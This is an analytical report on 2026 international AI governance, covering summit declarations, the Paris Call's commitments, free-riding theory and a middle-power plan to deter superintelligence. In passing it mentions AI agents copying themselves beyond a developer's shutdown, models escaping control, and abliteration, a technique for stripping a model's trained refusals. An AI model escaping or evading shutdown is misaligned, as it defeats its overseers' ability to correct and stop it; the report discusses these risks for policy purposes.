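The G7 summit in Évian began three days after Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to lunch with the leaders. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls this unprecedented. The leaders adopted nine declarations. The one on children included promises to make AI systems suit a user's age and to act together against AI-generated abuse material. G7 ministers had updated the Hiroshima questionnaire in May, but the leaders'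 texts didn't mention the Hiroshima process. The G7 works by consensus, so its texts on frontier AI can go only as far as the United States will accept.

### September at the United Nations

The Call for Control came from outside the G7. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started phoning other leaders after a researcher at Anthropic publicly warned about the pace of AI development. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products. He and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the call as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. News reports about a "twenty-country statement" at the UN refer to this call. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number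 of countries had risen to 21 a day later.

The signatories in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They make three requests:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks.
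- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region to get expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

The first request is odd because it is addressed to companies, and only a government can make testing mandatory. No signatory promised to pass a law. The third request goes further than earlier summits did, since an institution that enabled verification would do much more than hold discussions. But agreeing to "explore" such an institution does not commit anyone to creating it.

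President Trump rejected the idea almost at once. On 22 September he told the General Assembly that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported.

The Security Council discussed AI the next day, and Bengio addressed the Council. The heads of major AI companies pleaded with the UN to regulate the technology they were building, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), and Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger humanity. The Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state. But the United States and China are permanent members with a veto, so the Council cannot bind either host state against its will. The governments that later signed the Paris Call listed the meeting as groundwork for cooperation but did not mention any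 decision from it.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

### Canada and the EU

Canada and the European Union (2026) launched an "Alliance for the Future" in a joint statement from Montréal. It covers AI, trade, defence, energy and many other areas. They plan to work together on cloud services, computing power, data and models, partly to depend less on others.

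They also plan a framework for "democratic resilience", meaning the protection of elections and public debate, with better early warning. This makes the alliance unusual among the year's agreements, because it addresses democratic government at home as well as influence abroad. But it concentrates on foreign interference and manipulated information. An elected leader who used AI to escape parliamentary control would be a different problem, and an awkward one for two partners to raise with each other.

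The statement is a political commitment that mostly describes what Canada and the EU will do in the future. It could lead to firmer rules than the other declarations because the two already have a trade agreement, CETA, which they intend to use to bring their standards closer together. Shared standards for AI testing would be a natural use of the agreement and would give Canada some of the influence that comes with the EU's size.

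Governments are also signing more bilateral agreements. On 12 November, Britain and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

### The EU leaders in Dublin

All 27 EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for their first dedicated strategic discussion of AI. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, briefed them on Europe's place in the industry, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton joined the discussion of its dangers, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026).

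Money seems to have received more attention than safety. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty and promised a financing proposal at the leaders' next meeting. The sum is close to Leicht's estimate for a single frontier project, but it would have to pay for much more than that. Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (2026) noted that the plan for large computing sites was stalling as the leaders met.

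On safety, António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation. The leaders will return to AI governance in February 2027. EU leaders don't take formal decisions at informal meetings, so the Dublin meeting changed no law and released no money. It was valuable because it got heads of government to spend time on a subject they had mostly left to ministers and the Commission.

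### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security contains the most detailed promises of the year, and both governments and companies signed it. President Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November, and about 50 people took part, many by video.

Accounts differ on who signed the Paris Declaration. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands (2026), in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, lists the same countries plus Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, and the same companies except Japan's Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably more reliable on the countries because a signatory published it.

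OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either, nor did any Chinese developer. Germany and the European Commission had joined the Call for Control in September, but neither is on the Paris list.

| Subject | What signatories promise | What they leave open |
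|---|---|---|
| Test results | To publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format | Which findings are sensitive |
| Outside testing | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides when it is appropriate |
| Shutdown | Developers will have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | What would make a developer use them |
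| Safety standards | To comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise | What applies where no authority has set any |
| Liability | Governments recognise that the law must make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage | Which laws they will change, and when |
| Incidents | To recognise the value of better reporting and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | Whether there will be one |
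| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | When, and who will run them |

The shutdown promise is the most valuable new commitment for developers. The EU's AI Act may not cover a model that a company is still testing, and the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests. By signing, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that they need to be able to stop a model at that stage too. But the promise covers only operations "within their control". A developer can't shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, and it might not be able to stop an agent that has copied itself elsewhere.

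The clause on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support such testing "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that carries on as before can reasonably claim to comply. The standards clause similarly depends on national law, so it adds little in Britain until the government sets or recognises a standard.

The only specific mention of open-weight models concerns *abliteration*, a technique for removing a model's trained refusals by altering its weights. Developers acknowledge the danger but make no commitments about it, and say that efforts to address it should preserve the benefits of open models.

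The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power, and the text supports this. It sets no deadlines or penalties and assigns nobody to check whether signatories comply. It also has no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc points out. If OpenAI found that a new model could break into a water company's control system, it could disclose the risk, keep a working shutdown switch and release the model anyway without clearly breaking a promise. A shared limit would have to name that ability and state what a developer must do before release. The Seoul commitments at least required each company to set such a limit for itself.

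A public promise can have some effect even without a penalty. A journalist, an investor or a regulator can ask Anthropic to show its shutdown procedure for models in training, and refusing would embarrass the company. Governments could also keep the whistleblower promise without waiting for anyone else. The EU's AI Office already had a confidential channel in July, so the other signatories have an example to copy.

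### Whether to admit governments that are not democracies

Bahrain, which signed both declarations, is a monarchy whose voters cannot remove the government. The United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which signed the Call for Control, are not democracies either.

The form of government makes little difference to some dangers. A model that escapes its developer's control in Abu Dhabi could do as much damage as one that escapes in Amsterdam. The United Arab Emirates is becoming an important location for data centres, so a testing agreement that left it out would leave developers a convenient place to run untested models. Any agreement that limits frontier development will also eventually need China, which is hard to reconcile with admitting only democracies. A group with members from the Gulf, Africa and Asia is also harder to dismiss as a Western club.

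One drawback of a mixed membership is that it can limit what the members agree on. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call contains the words "democracy" or "human rights". The governments in the first ask that AI comply with international law, and those in the second speak of protecting citizens and institutions. Canada and the EU, by contrast, name democracy as a shared value and plan work to protect it. The mixed membership may not be the reason for the omissions, since a text on technical safety could leave out these subjects anyway. But it would be hard to get Bahrain to sign a promise that police will not use AI to find the government's critics.

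The other difficulty is that governments could misuse the secrets they are given. The Paris signatories want rapid alerts about serious cyber incidents, but an alert about a new way to break into phones would also help a security service that spies on dissidents. In 2021 the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found that Bahrain's government had hacked activists' phones. The whistleblower promise also means less in a country where people who criticise the authorities can go to prison.

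Whether admitting a new member is worth these problems depends on what it contributes. The Emirates bring computing power, capital and domestic AI developers. Bahrain brings much less, so the Paris group took on most of the same problems for a smaller gain. It would be sensible to open safety testing to any government that accepts the same inspections, but to send sensitive alerts only to governments whose courts and parliaments can supervise their security services. Work on protecting elections belongs in a separate group of democracies, like the one Canada and the EU are planning.

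### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In September, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a global body for "technology stability" modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The G20 set up that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Carney chaired it for seven years. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including American and Chinese ones. The board has no legal power over banks or governments. Its members agree on standards for banks, apply them through their own laws, and review one another's progress.

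An AI version might work the same way. Members would agree on how to test whether a model can attack a power grid, for example, and each country's regulator would require developers to run the test. The board would publish a list of which countries required it, which might embarrass the other governments into doing the same. Developers would have to run one test instead of twenty.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described a more ambitious board that would itself evaluate models before release. He discussed it with G7 and G20 governments in September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The Financial Stability Board does not inspect individual banks, so this would be a new power. Solomon's board would also need access to unreleased models, which depends on the developers and, as British testers found in September,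 on the White House.

Another weakness of the comparison with finance is that the Financial Stability Board works because its members can already give banks orders at home. A board of AI security institutes could agree on excellent standards that few members had the power to apply. The support of the EU's AI Office would be especially useful because it has that power.

The proposal has some support outside government. Three civil society groups, including CeSIA, sent EU leaders an open letter asking them to back the board, and Uuk lists two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among its supporters. Canada signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, but neither mentions the board by name, though the Call for Control describes a similar institution. When reporters asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading the effort, he talked about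 domestic policy instead.

The global tech stability board was still a proposal in early December. On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

The UN already has two new bodies for AI. Neither was designed to test models or give orders to a developer.

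| | Technology Stability Board | UN scientific panel | UN global dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Undecided | 40 experts from all five UN regions | All 193 member states, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Main job | Evaluate models before release | Report on the scientific evidence | Discuss how to govern AI |
| Status in December 2026 | Proposal | First report published; three-year mandate | One session held; one more due in May 2027 |

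Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In its first report, the panel said that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. At that rate, the tasks would be three to eight times as long by the next annual report. The panel plans shorter briefs before then, but on the environment, child safety and how well different rules work.

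The chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This may help governments that disagree about policy accept the same facts. It also leaves others to decide what result should stop a release.

The global dialogue, the first international forum on AI to seat every UN member, met for the first time in Geneva in July. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers had received, governments put help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Putting capacity first makes sense for a country with few data centres or engineers, which may see missing out on AI as the more immediate danger. Such countries are unlikely to join a pact that offers them only restrictions.

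The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues held later that month saw the dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape global rules on AI. Others found it abstract and doubted that the UN would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models. Little that happened in New York suggested that these doubts were wrong.

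### The EU's push for a global pact

The EU began a new attempt at a worldwide agreement after the American midterms in November. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that officials hope a weaker President Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make one easier to reach. Von der Leyen sees the new Congress as a chance to discuss global rules, though she expects it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, is pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argues that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face often cross borders and will probably happen again.

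The midterms help less than this suggests. In the United States the president negotiates treaties, and 67 of the 100 senators must approve them, far more than the Democrats have. Congress could instead pass a law with the same testing and reporting rules as other countries, but the president could veto it.

The United States and China have also been gathering supporters. The AI Opportunity Partnership, the pro-growth declaration that Washington promoted in June, has 35 signatories including the United States. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that the Chinese organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and that some observers thought it was mainly for show. In practice, a country can join several of these groups, as Kazakhstan has done with China's organisation, Pax Silica and the Call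 for Control.

Virkkunen's three routes are not equally promising. The United States will hold the G7 presidency in 2027 and set its agenda, so the EU can expect little there unless the US government changes its position. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes both host states as well as India, Brazil and South Africa. Reporting serious incidents may be the easiest place to start, because governments could agree to warn one another without first agreeing on which models to stop.

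## Why collective action is hard

Dozens of governments called for safer frontier AI in 2026, in the Paris Call and elsewhere, but hardly any bound themselves to measures that required sacrifice. Disagreement about what to do may explain this, but even governments that agree completely can fail to act together, because each is better off leaving the sacrifices to the others.

### Free-riding and self-enforcing agreements

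The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when people can enjoy something whether or not they help provide it, each has a reason to *free-ride*, or leave the work to others. Olson thought the problem was worse in large groups, where one contribution makes little difference. A group may still get what it wants if one member benefits enough to provide it alone.

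A government can deal with free-riding at home by taxing everyone, but no authority can tax states. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines what treaties can achieve when no outside authority can enforce them. Such a treaty lasts only if it is *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no non-member gains by joining.

States that each act in their own interest may achieve little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of twenty states can pay 10 to make AI safer, and each payment is worth 3 to every state, including the one that paid. A state that pays alone loses 7. If all twenty pay, each gets 60 for its 10, and their combined net gain is 1,000.

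| States that pay | Net gain of each payer | Gain of each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 150 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 200 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 250 |
| 15 | 35 | 45 | 750 |
| 20 | 50 | – | 1,000 |

An agreement among only three states would fail, because each would get back 9 for the 10 it contributed. With four members, each gets back 12, a net gain of 2, and the agreement is stable. If one member left, the other three would stop contributing, and the state that left would lose its gain of 2. If an outsider joined, its gain would drop from 12 to 5. The agreement therefore stays at four members and produces a fifth of what the twenty states could have had if all of them contributed.

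Penalties on outsiders can change this. An outsider loses 7 by joining, so a penalty of 8, perhaps through lost trade, makes joining worthwhile however many members there already are, and all twenty states join. But penalties also hurt the states that impose them. If the members together lose 2 for each outsider they penalise, four members facing sixteen outsiders would lose 8 each, far more than they gain from the agreement, so outsiders could ignore the threat. Fifteen members facing five outsiders would lose less than 1 each.

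Members could instead agree that nobody pays until fifteen states have joined. Each of the fifteen would then stay, because leaving would end an agreement worth 35 to it. However, if only fourteen joined, they would still gain 32 each by changing the rule and going ahead. A state that expects this can stay out, and the next can reason the same way. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, notes that governments do renegotiate treaties, and that renegotiation can make full cooperation impossible to sustain among three or more countries.

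*A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) reaches the more discouraging conclusion that a treaty can sustain cooperation among about 200 countries only when the gains are small. When the gains are large, a few states can profit from cooperating on their own, so the rest can free-ride. If each payment in the example were worth 0.6 instead of 3, an agreement would need seventeen members and would achieve 34 of a possible 40.

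Governments can free-ride even when they join a treaty, by agreeing to do less than the problem requires, so a long list of signatures is little proof that they are cooperating enough. The New Delhi declaration on AI is an example.

### How the theory applies to AI

Some cooperation on AI is much easier than the example suggests. When regulators choose a common format for test results, each wants to use whatever the others use. Economists call this a coordination game, and it helps explain why ten governments and blocs could agree on how to measure models, while few governments have ordered a developer to act on the results.

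Real states also differ in what they can contribute and what they risk. The EU may be large enough to act alone, like Olson's single member, because safer models would benefit so many people there. Switzerland already relies on European rules without paying to enforce them. South Korea and Taiwan could contribute more than most through their place in the chip supply chain, but they depend on American military protection. Kenya has less to fear from the United States, but it also has much less that it could withhold.

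Tran uses the cases of South Korea, Singapore and India to argue that technologically capable states gain influence by delaying commitments, aligning with each great power on some issues and mediating between them. A state that joins a demanding agreement gives up some of its freedom to do this.

Unanimity rules also make collective action harder inside regional blocs, because the bloc can do only what its most reluctant member accepts. The EU needs all 27 members to agree on taxes and sanctions. In 2019 a few governments, including Ireland's, blocked a European digital tax that most others wanted. A government may block a measure whose aim it supports because it fears retaliation more than its neighbours do. The Commission does not need a unanimous vote to enforce the AI Act, so foreign pressure on one government has less effect on existing law than on a new measure.

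An outside power can also offer one member a separate deal. In the example, each of the four members nets only 2, so an offer worth 3 to one of them would end an agreement worth 200 to the world. Washington has made many such deals on digital policy. The American Prospect reports that its October 2025 trade deals with Malaysia and Cambodia left out the broad exemptions that once gave governments room to make future technology rules. In June 2025, Canada dropped its 3% tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks. These choices may have been sensible for the governments that made them, but they also left the remaining governments more exposed to pressure.

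### Trade pressure

American technology companies ask their government to apply this pressure. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives sees 260 complaints from ten of their lobby groups as evidence of a strategy to have every regulation treated as a trade barrier, so that Washington can dismantle the rules one country at a time.

CCIA (2025), one of the ten groups, says such complaints are one of the main bases for the US government's yearly report on trade barriers. Its own submission listed 516 barriers in 61 countries, a total that differs from the mapping's because the two count differently. *Map*, by Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the policy, found that the government's 2026 report targeted digital rules, including AI regulations, in 76 countries, up from 65 a year earlier. A listing doesn't mean that Washington will act, but a government can learn from it which of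 its laws could cause trouble.

The EU has faced more direct threats. Most concern digital services taxes, the Digital Markets Act (which restrains the largest platforms) or the Digital Services Act (which covers online safety). The table combines reports from The Hill, Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, Euronews' *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over EU digital tax* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

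| Date | Target | Threat or action |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Countries with "discriminatory" digital rules or taxes | Extra tariffs and limits on chip sales |
| December 2025 | EU digital rules | Fees or restrictions on European service companies, with SAP and Mistral AI among those named |
| June 2026 | Digital services taxes | 100% tariffs |
| July 2026 | EU fines on American companies, a day after an €890 million fine on Google | A formal trade investigation, which can lead to tariffs |

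The threats have slowed the EU but not stopped it. In September 2025 it reportedly held back a fine on Google because its trade commissioner had doubts, but imposed it a few days later. In November 2026 EU leaders were considering a 3% digital tax for the next long-term budget, and the tech lobby group CCIA tried to stop it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*). Two days later *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quoted von der Leyen as saying the tax had "broad support", though sharp divisions remained. Canada, with a much smaller market, gave up a similar tax.

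Dropping a rule may not give much protection from tariffs either. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* reports that the United States had imposed duties of at least 10% on about 60 trading partners a day before July's threat.

American officials see themselves as responding to discrimination. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues that European technology rules unfairly target American companies and that retaliation is justified because warnings have failed. Public Citizen replies that the rules apply neutrally. Both have a point, since even neutral rules for the largest platforms will mostly affect American ones. The charge of discrimination is weaker against the AI Act's duties on model providers, which also apply to France's Mistral. None of the four threats was mainly about those duties, so the first large fine on an American frontier developer would be a better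 test of how Washington reacts to them.

### A plan to stop superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal for middle powers is a binding agreement to deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. It builds on *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which predicts that a race to superintelligence would end with one country gaining decisive power over all the others, people losing control of the AI, or a country that is falling behind attacking the leader while it still can.

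Middle powers have little chance of winning such a race or of stopping it alone. The paper predicts that some of them will make what it calls the "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower and hoping that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the middle power picks the winner, and the winner keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war, and then respects an ally that can no longer resist it. If a government put the chances of these four conditions at 60%, 70%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones held, it would be giving the wager less than a 25% chance of success.

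Those percentages are invented, and the argument assumes AI will speed up its own development until nobody can catch the leader. If progress slows, or several countries' models stay close in capability, siding with the United States is a more ordinary alliance, and it makes more sense to bargain for access, as Forethought recommends.

Under the proposed agreement, members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country pursued dangerous research outside the agreed checks, members would respond in stages:

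1. tighter export controls
2. targeted sanctions
3. a broad embargo
4. complete economic isolation
5. in extreme cases, a claim to the right of self-defence, as if the research were an armed attack.

Members would announce in advance which kind of research triggers which response. They would also act at the same time, so that no member faced retaliation alone.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU and India would just meet both thresholds, with roughly 21% of GDP and 23% of the population, but India did not even sign September's Call for Control. Without India, the EU would need partners with about 1.2 billion people, more than the combined population of Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria, Mexico and Japan.

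For verification, the plan relies on a system like the one in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

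A coalition of middle powers could not count on the consent of the United States or China, the leaders in AI. Without it, the coalition could inspect data centres on its own territory but not in those two countries, where it would have to rely on satellite images, chip sales data and leaks. These sources are better for detecting large data centres than advances in research.

### Would the agreement hold?

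The plan includes both remedies from the twenty-state example. The 20% threshold means that no state has to make sacrifices while the group is too small to matter, and the trade restrictions penalise outsiders. But members would have to give up most American and Chinese AI services, and Washington could retaliate against each of them separately, whatever they had promised to do together. The plan's designers accept that this is a serious problem and suggest very heavy penalties for members that leave. These might keep members in, but they would also give a cautious government a good reason not to join.

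The two most important outsiders are also the hardest to influence. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting military superiority within a few years might accept an embargo until then. Stopping such a government would take very severe penalties, which would also be the most expensive to impose.

The agreement also needs to cover almost everyone who could build superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb, but a single superintelligence built by an outsider could be enough for disaster. MIRI argues that a coalition without full membership could still work if it controlled advanced chips, chip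 factories and cloud services. This is plausible if the coalition includes the United States. Middle powers alone could withhold chipmaking machines, but most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States.

The designers' best reply is that leaders who truly believed superintelligence would destroy their country, or leave it permanently under another state's control, would not give up the agreement for a trade deal. In the example, each payment would then be worth more than 10 to the state that made it, so every state would pay whatever the others did. The agreement could therefore hold among governments that were already convinced, though few act that way today, but it probably would not hold among those that joined for other reasons.

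### Could it start the war it aims to prevent?

The right of self-defence is the most dangerous part of the plan. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and treating research as an armed attack would stretch that definition a long way. MIRI's *Summary* also accepts narrow cyber and military operations as a last resort, but its design has the strongest states acting together, mostly against weaker ones. Under this plan, middle powers would be threatening two nuclear-armed states, one of which protects many of them. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons, but few people would believe a threat to use them over a training run.

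Some strategists expect great powers to attack a rival's data centres anyway, by hacking or with missiles, before they let it build superintelligence. Delaney examines this forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. If they are right, the agreement could help by replacing a sudden strike with announced steps, most of them economic. But a host state that saw the coalition forming might hide its research or hurry to finish. Better monitoring could also make an attack more likely. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that countries are more likely to attack when they can see that they are losing. The members could reduce the danger by adopting only the economic measures, which would deter less but give nobody a reason to expect an attack.

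Others would start with the two leading countries, the United States and China. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed an essay that calls for a "verified slowdown" by both, spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The theory gives this idea some support, because two countries that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation more easily than twenty. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific fur seal treaty, which had only four members, as a success. Middle powers could contribute testers or neutral places for inspections. But the United States and China would both have to want the deal, and President Trump has already rejected global control of AI.

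### What the Montreal Protocol had

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that almost every country can be persuaded to join a costly treaty. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Barrett explains that outsiders believed the threat because, without the restrictions, production would have moved to non-members and undone the members' work. Rich members also paid the costs of poorer ones, which made the penalties fairer. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members got it to comply by threatening its trade.

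| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leading producer's government | The United States wanted a treaty | The United States opposes global control |
| Substitutes | Chemical companies could sell replacements | An older or weaker model, which gives up some ability |
| Detection | Scientists can measure the chemicals in the air | Training takes place inside private data centres |
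| Effect of trade limits on members | They stop production from moving abroad | They cut members off from some of the best models |
| Help for poorer countries | Rich members pay for the change | Mostly promises of training and expertise |
| A few countries stay out | The ozone layer recovers more slowly | One dangerous model could affect everyone |

The most important difference between AI and banned chemicals may be how easily violations can be detected. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, scientists detected the rise in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. No instrument can detect a secret training run from another continent in the same way. Tran adds that AI changes faster, has uses across the economy and is mostly controlled by private companies.

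Governments could still copy part of the Montreal Protocol. If several large markets admitted only models that had passed an agreed test, developers that paid for testing would no longer lose customers there to developers that skipped it. Members would then have their own reason to keep the rule, as they did under the protocol. Poorer countries could receive free testing and computing time for joining. The rule would cover models on sale, but not models that developers keep for their own use.

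### Does it take a crisis?

Schwab and colleagues summarise a Chatham House argument that binding global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Until then, private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry prevents firm commitments, and international institutions cannot enforce anything. Even after a crisis, the argument goes, governments would succeed only where they could build on existing institutions.

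The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had used an existing agency to adopt a binding convention on warning one another of nuclear accidents. Other crises have produced much less cooperation. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they did so without the United States. The AI incidents of summer 2026 crossed borders too, but they led only to declarations, perhaps because they did little lasting damage.

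A crisis also doesn't remove the reason to free-ride. Suppose a crisis convinced all twenty states in the example that each payment was worth 6 instead of 3. Two states would then be enough for a stable agreement, and the other eighteen would let them pay. The total would rise only from 200 to 220, when it could reach 2,200 if all twenty paid. A crisis helps more if it makes governments willing to penalise outsiders, or if it persuades the United States and China that they are in danger themselves.

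The word "only" also seems too strong. The EU's AI Act binds 27 countries, and governments adopted it without an AI disaster. Schwab and colleagues also describe a rival view, "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared tests and market expectations that work much like regulation. This process may be enough for testing and incident reports, but it seems less likely to stop a government that expects a decisive military advantage.

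The two views can be combined, because governments build emergency treaties from the drafts and institutions they already have. States that had agreed beforehand how to test for dangerous abilities and who warns whom could make those rules binding within months of an accident. But waiting for an accident is a poor plan for the worst dangers, because if people lost control of a superintelligence, they might have no chance to negotiate afterwards.
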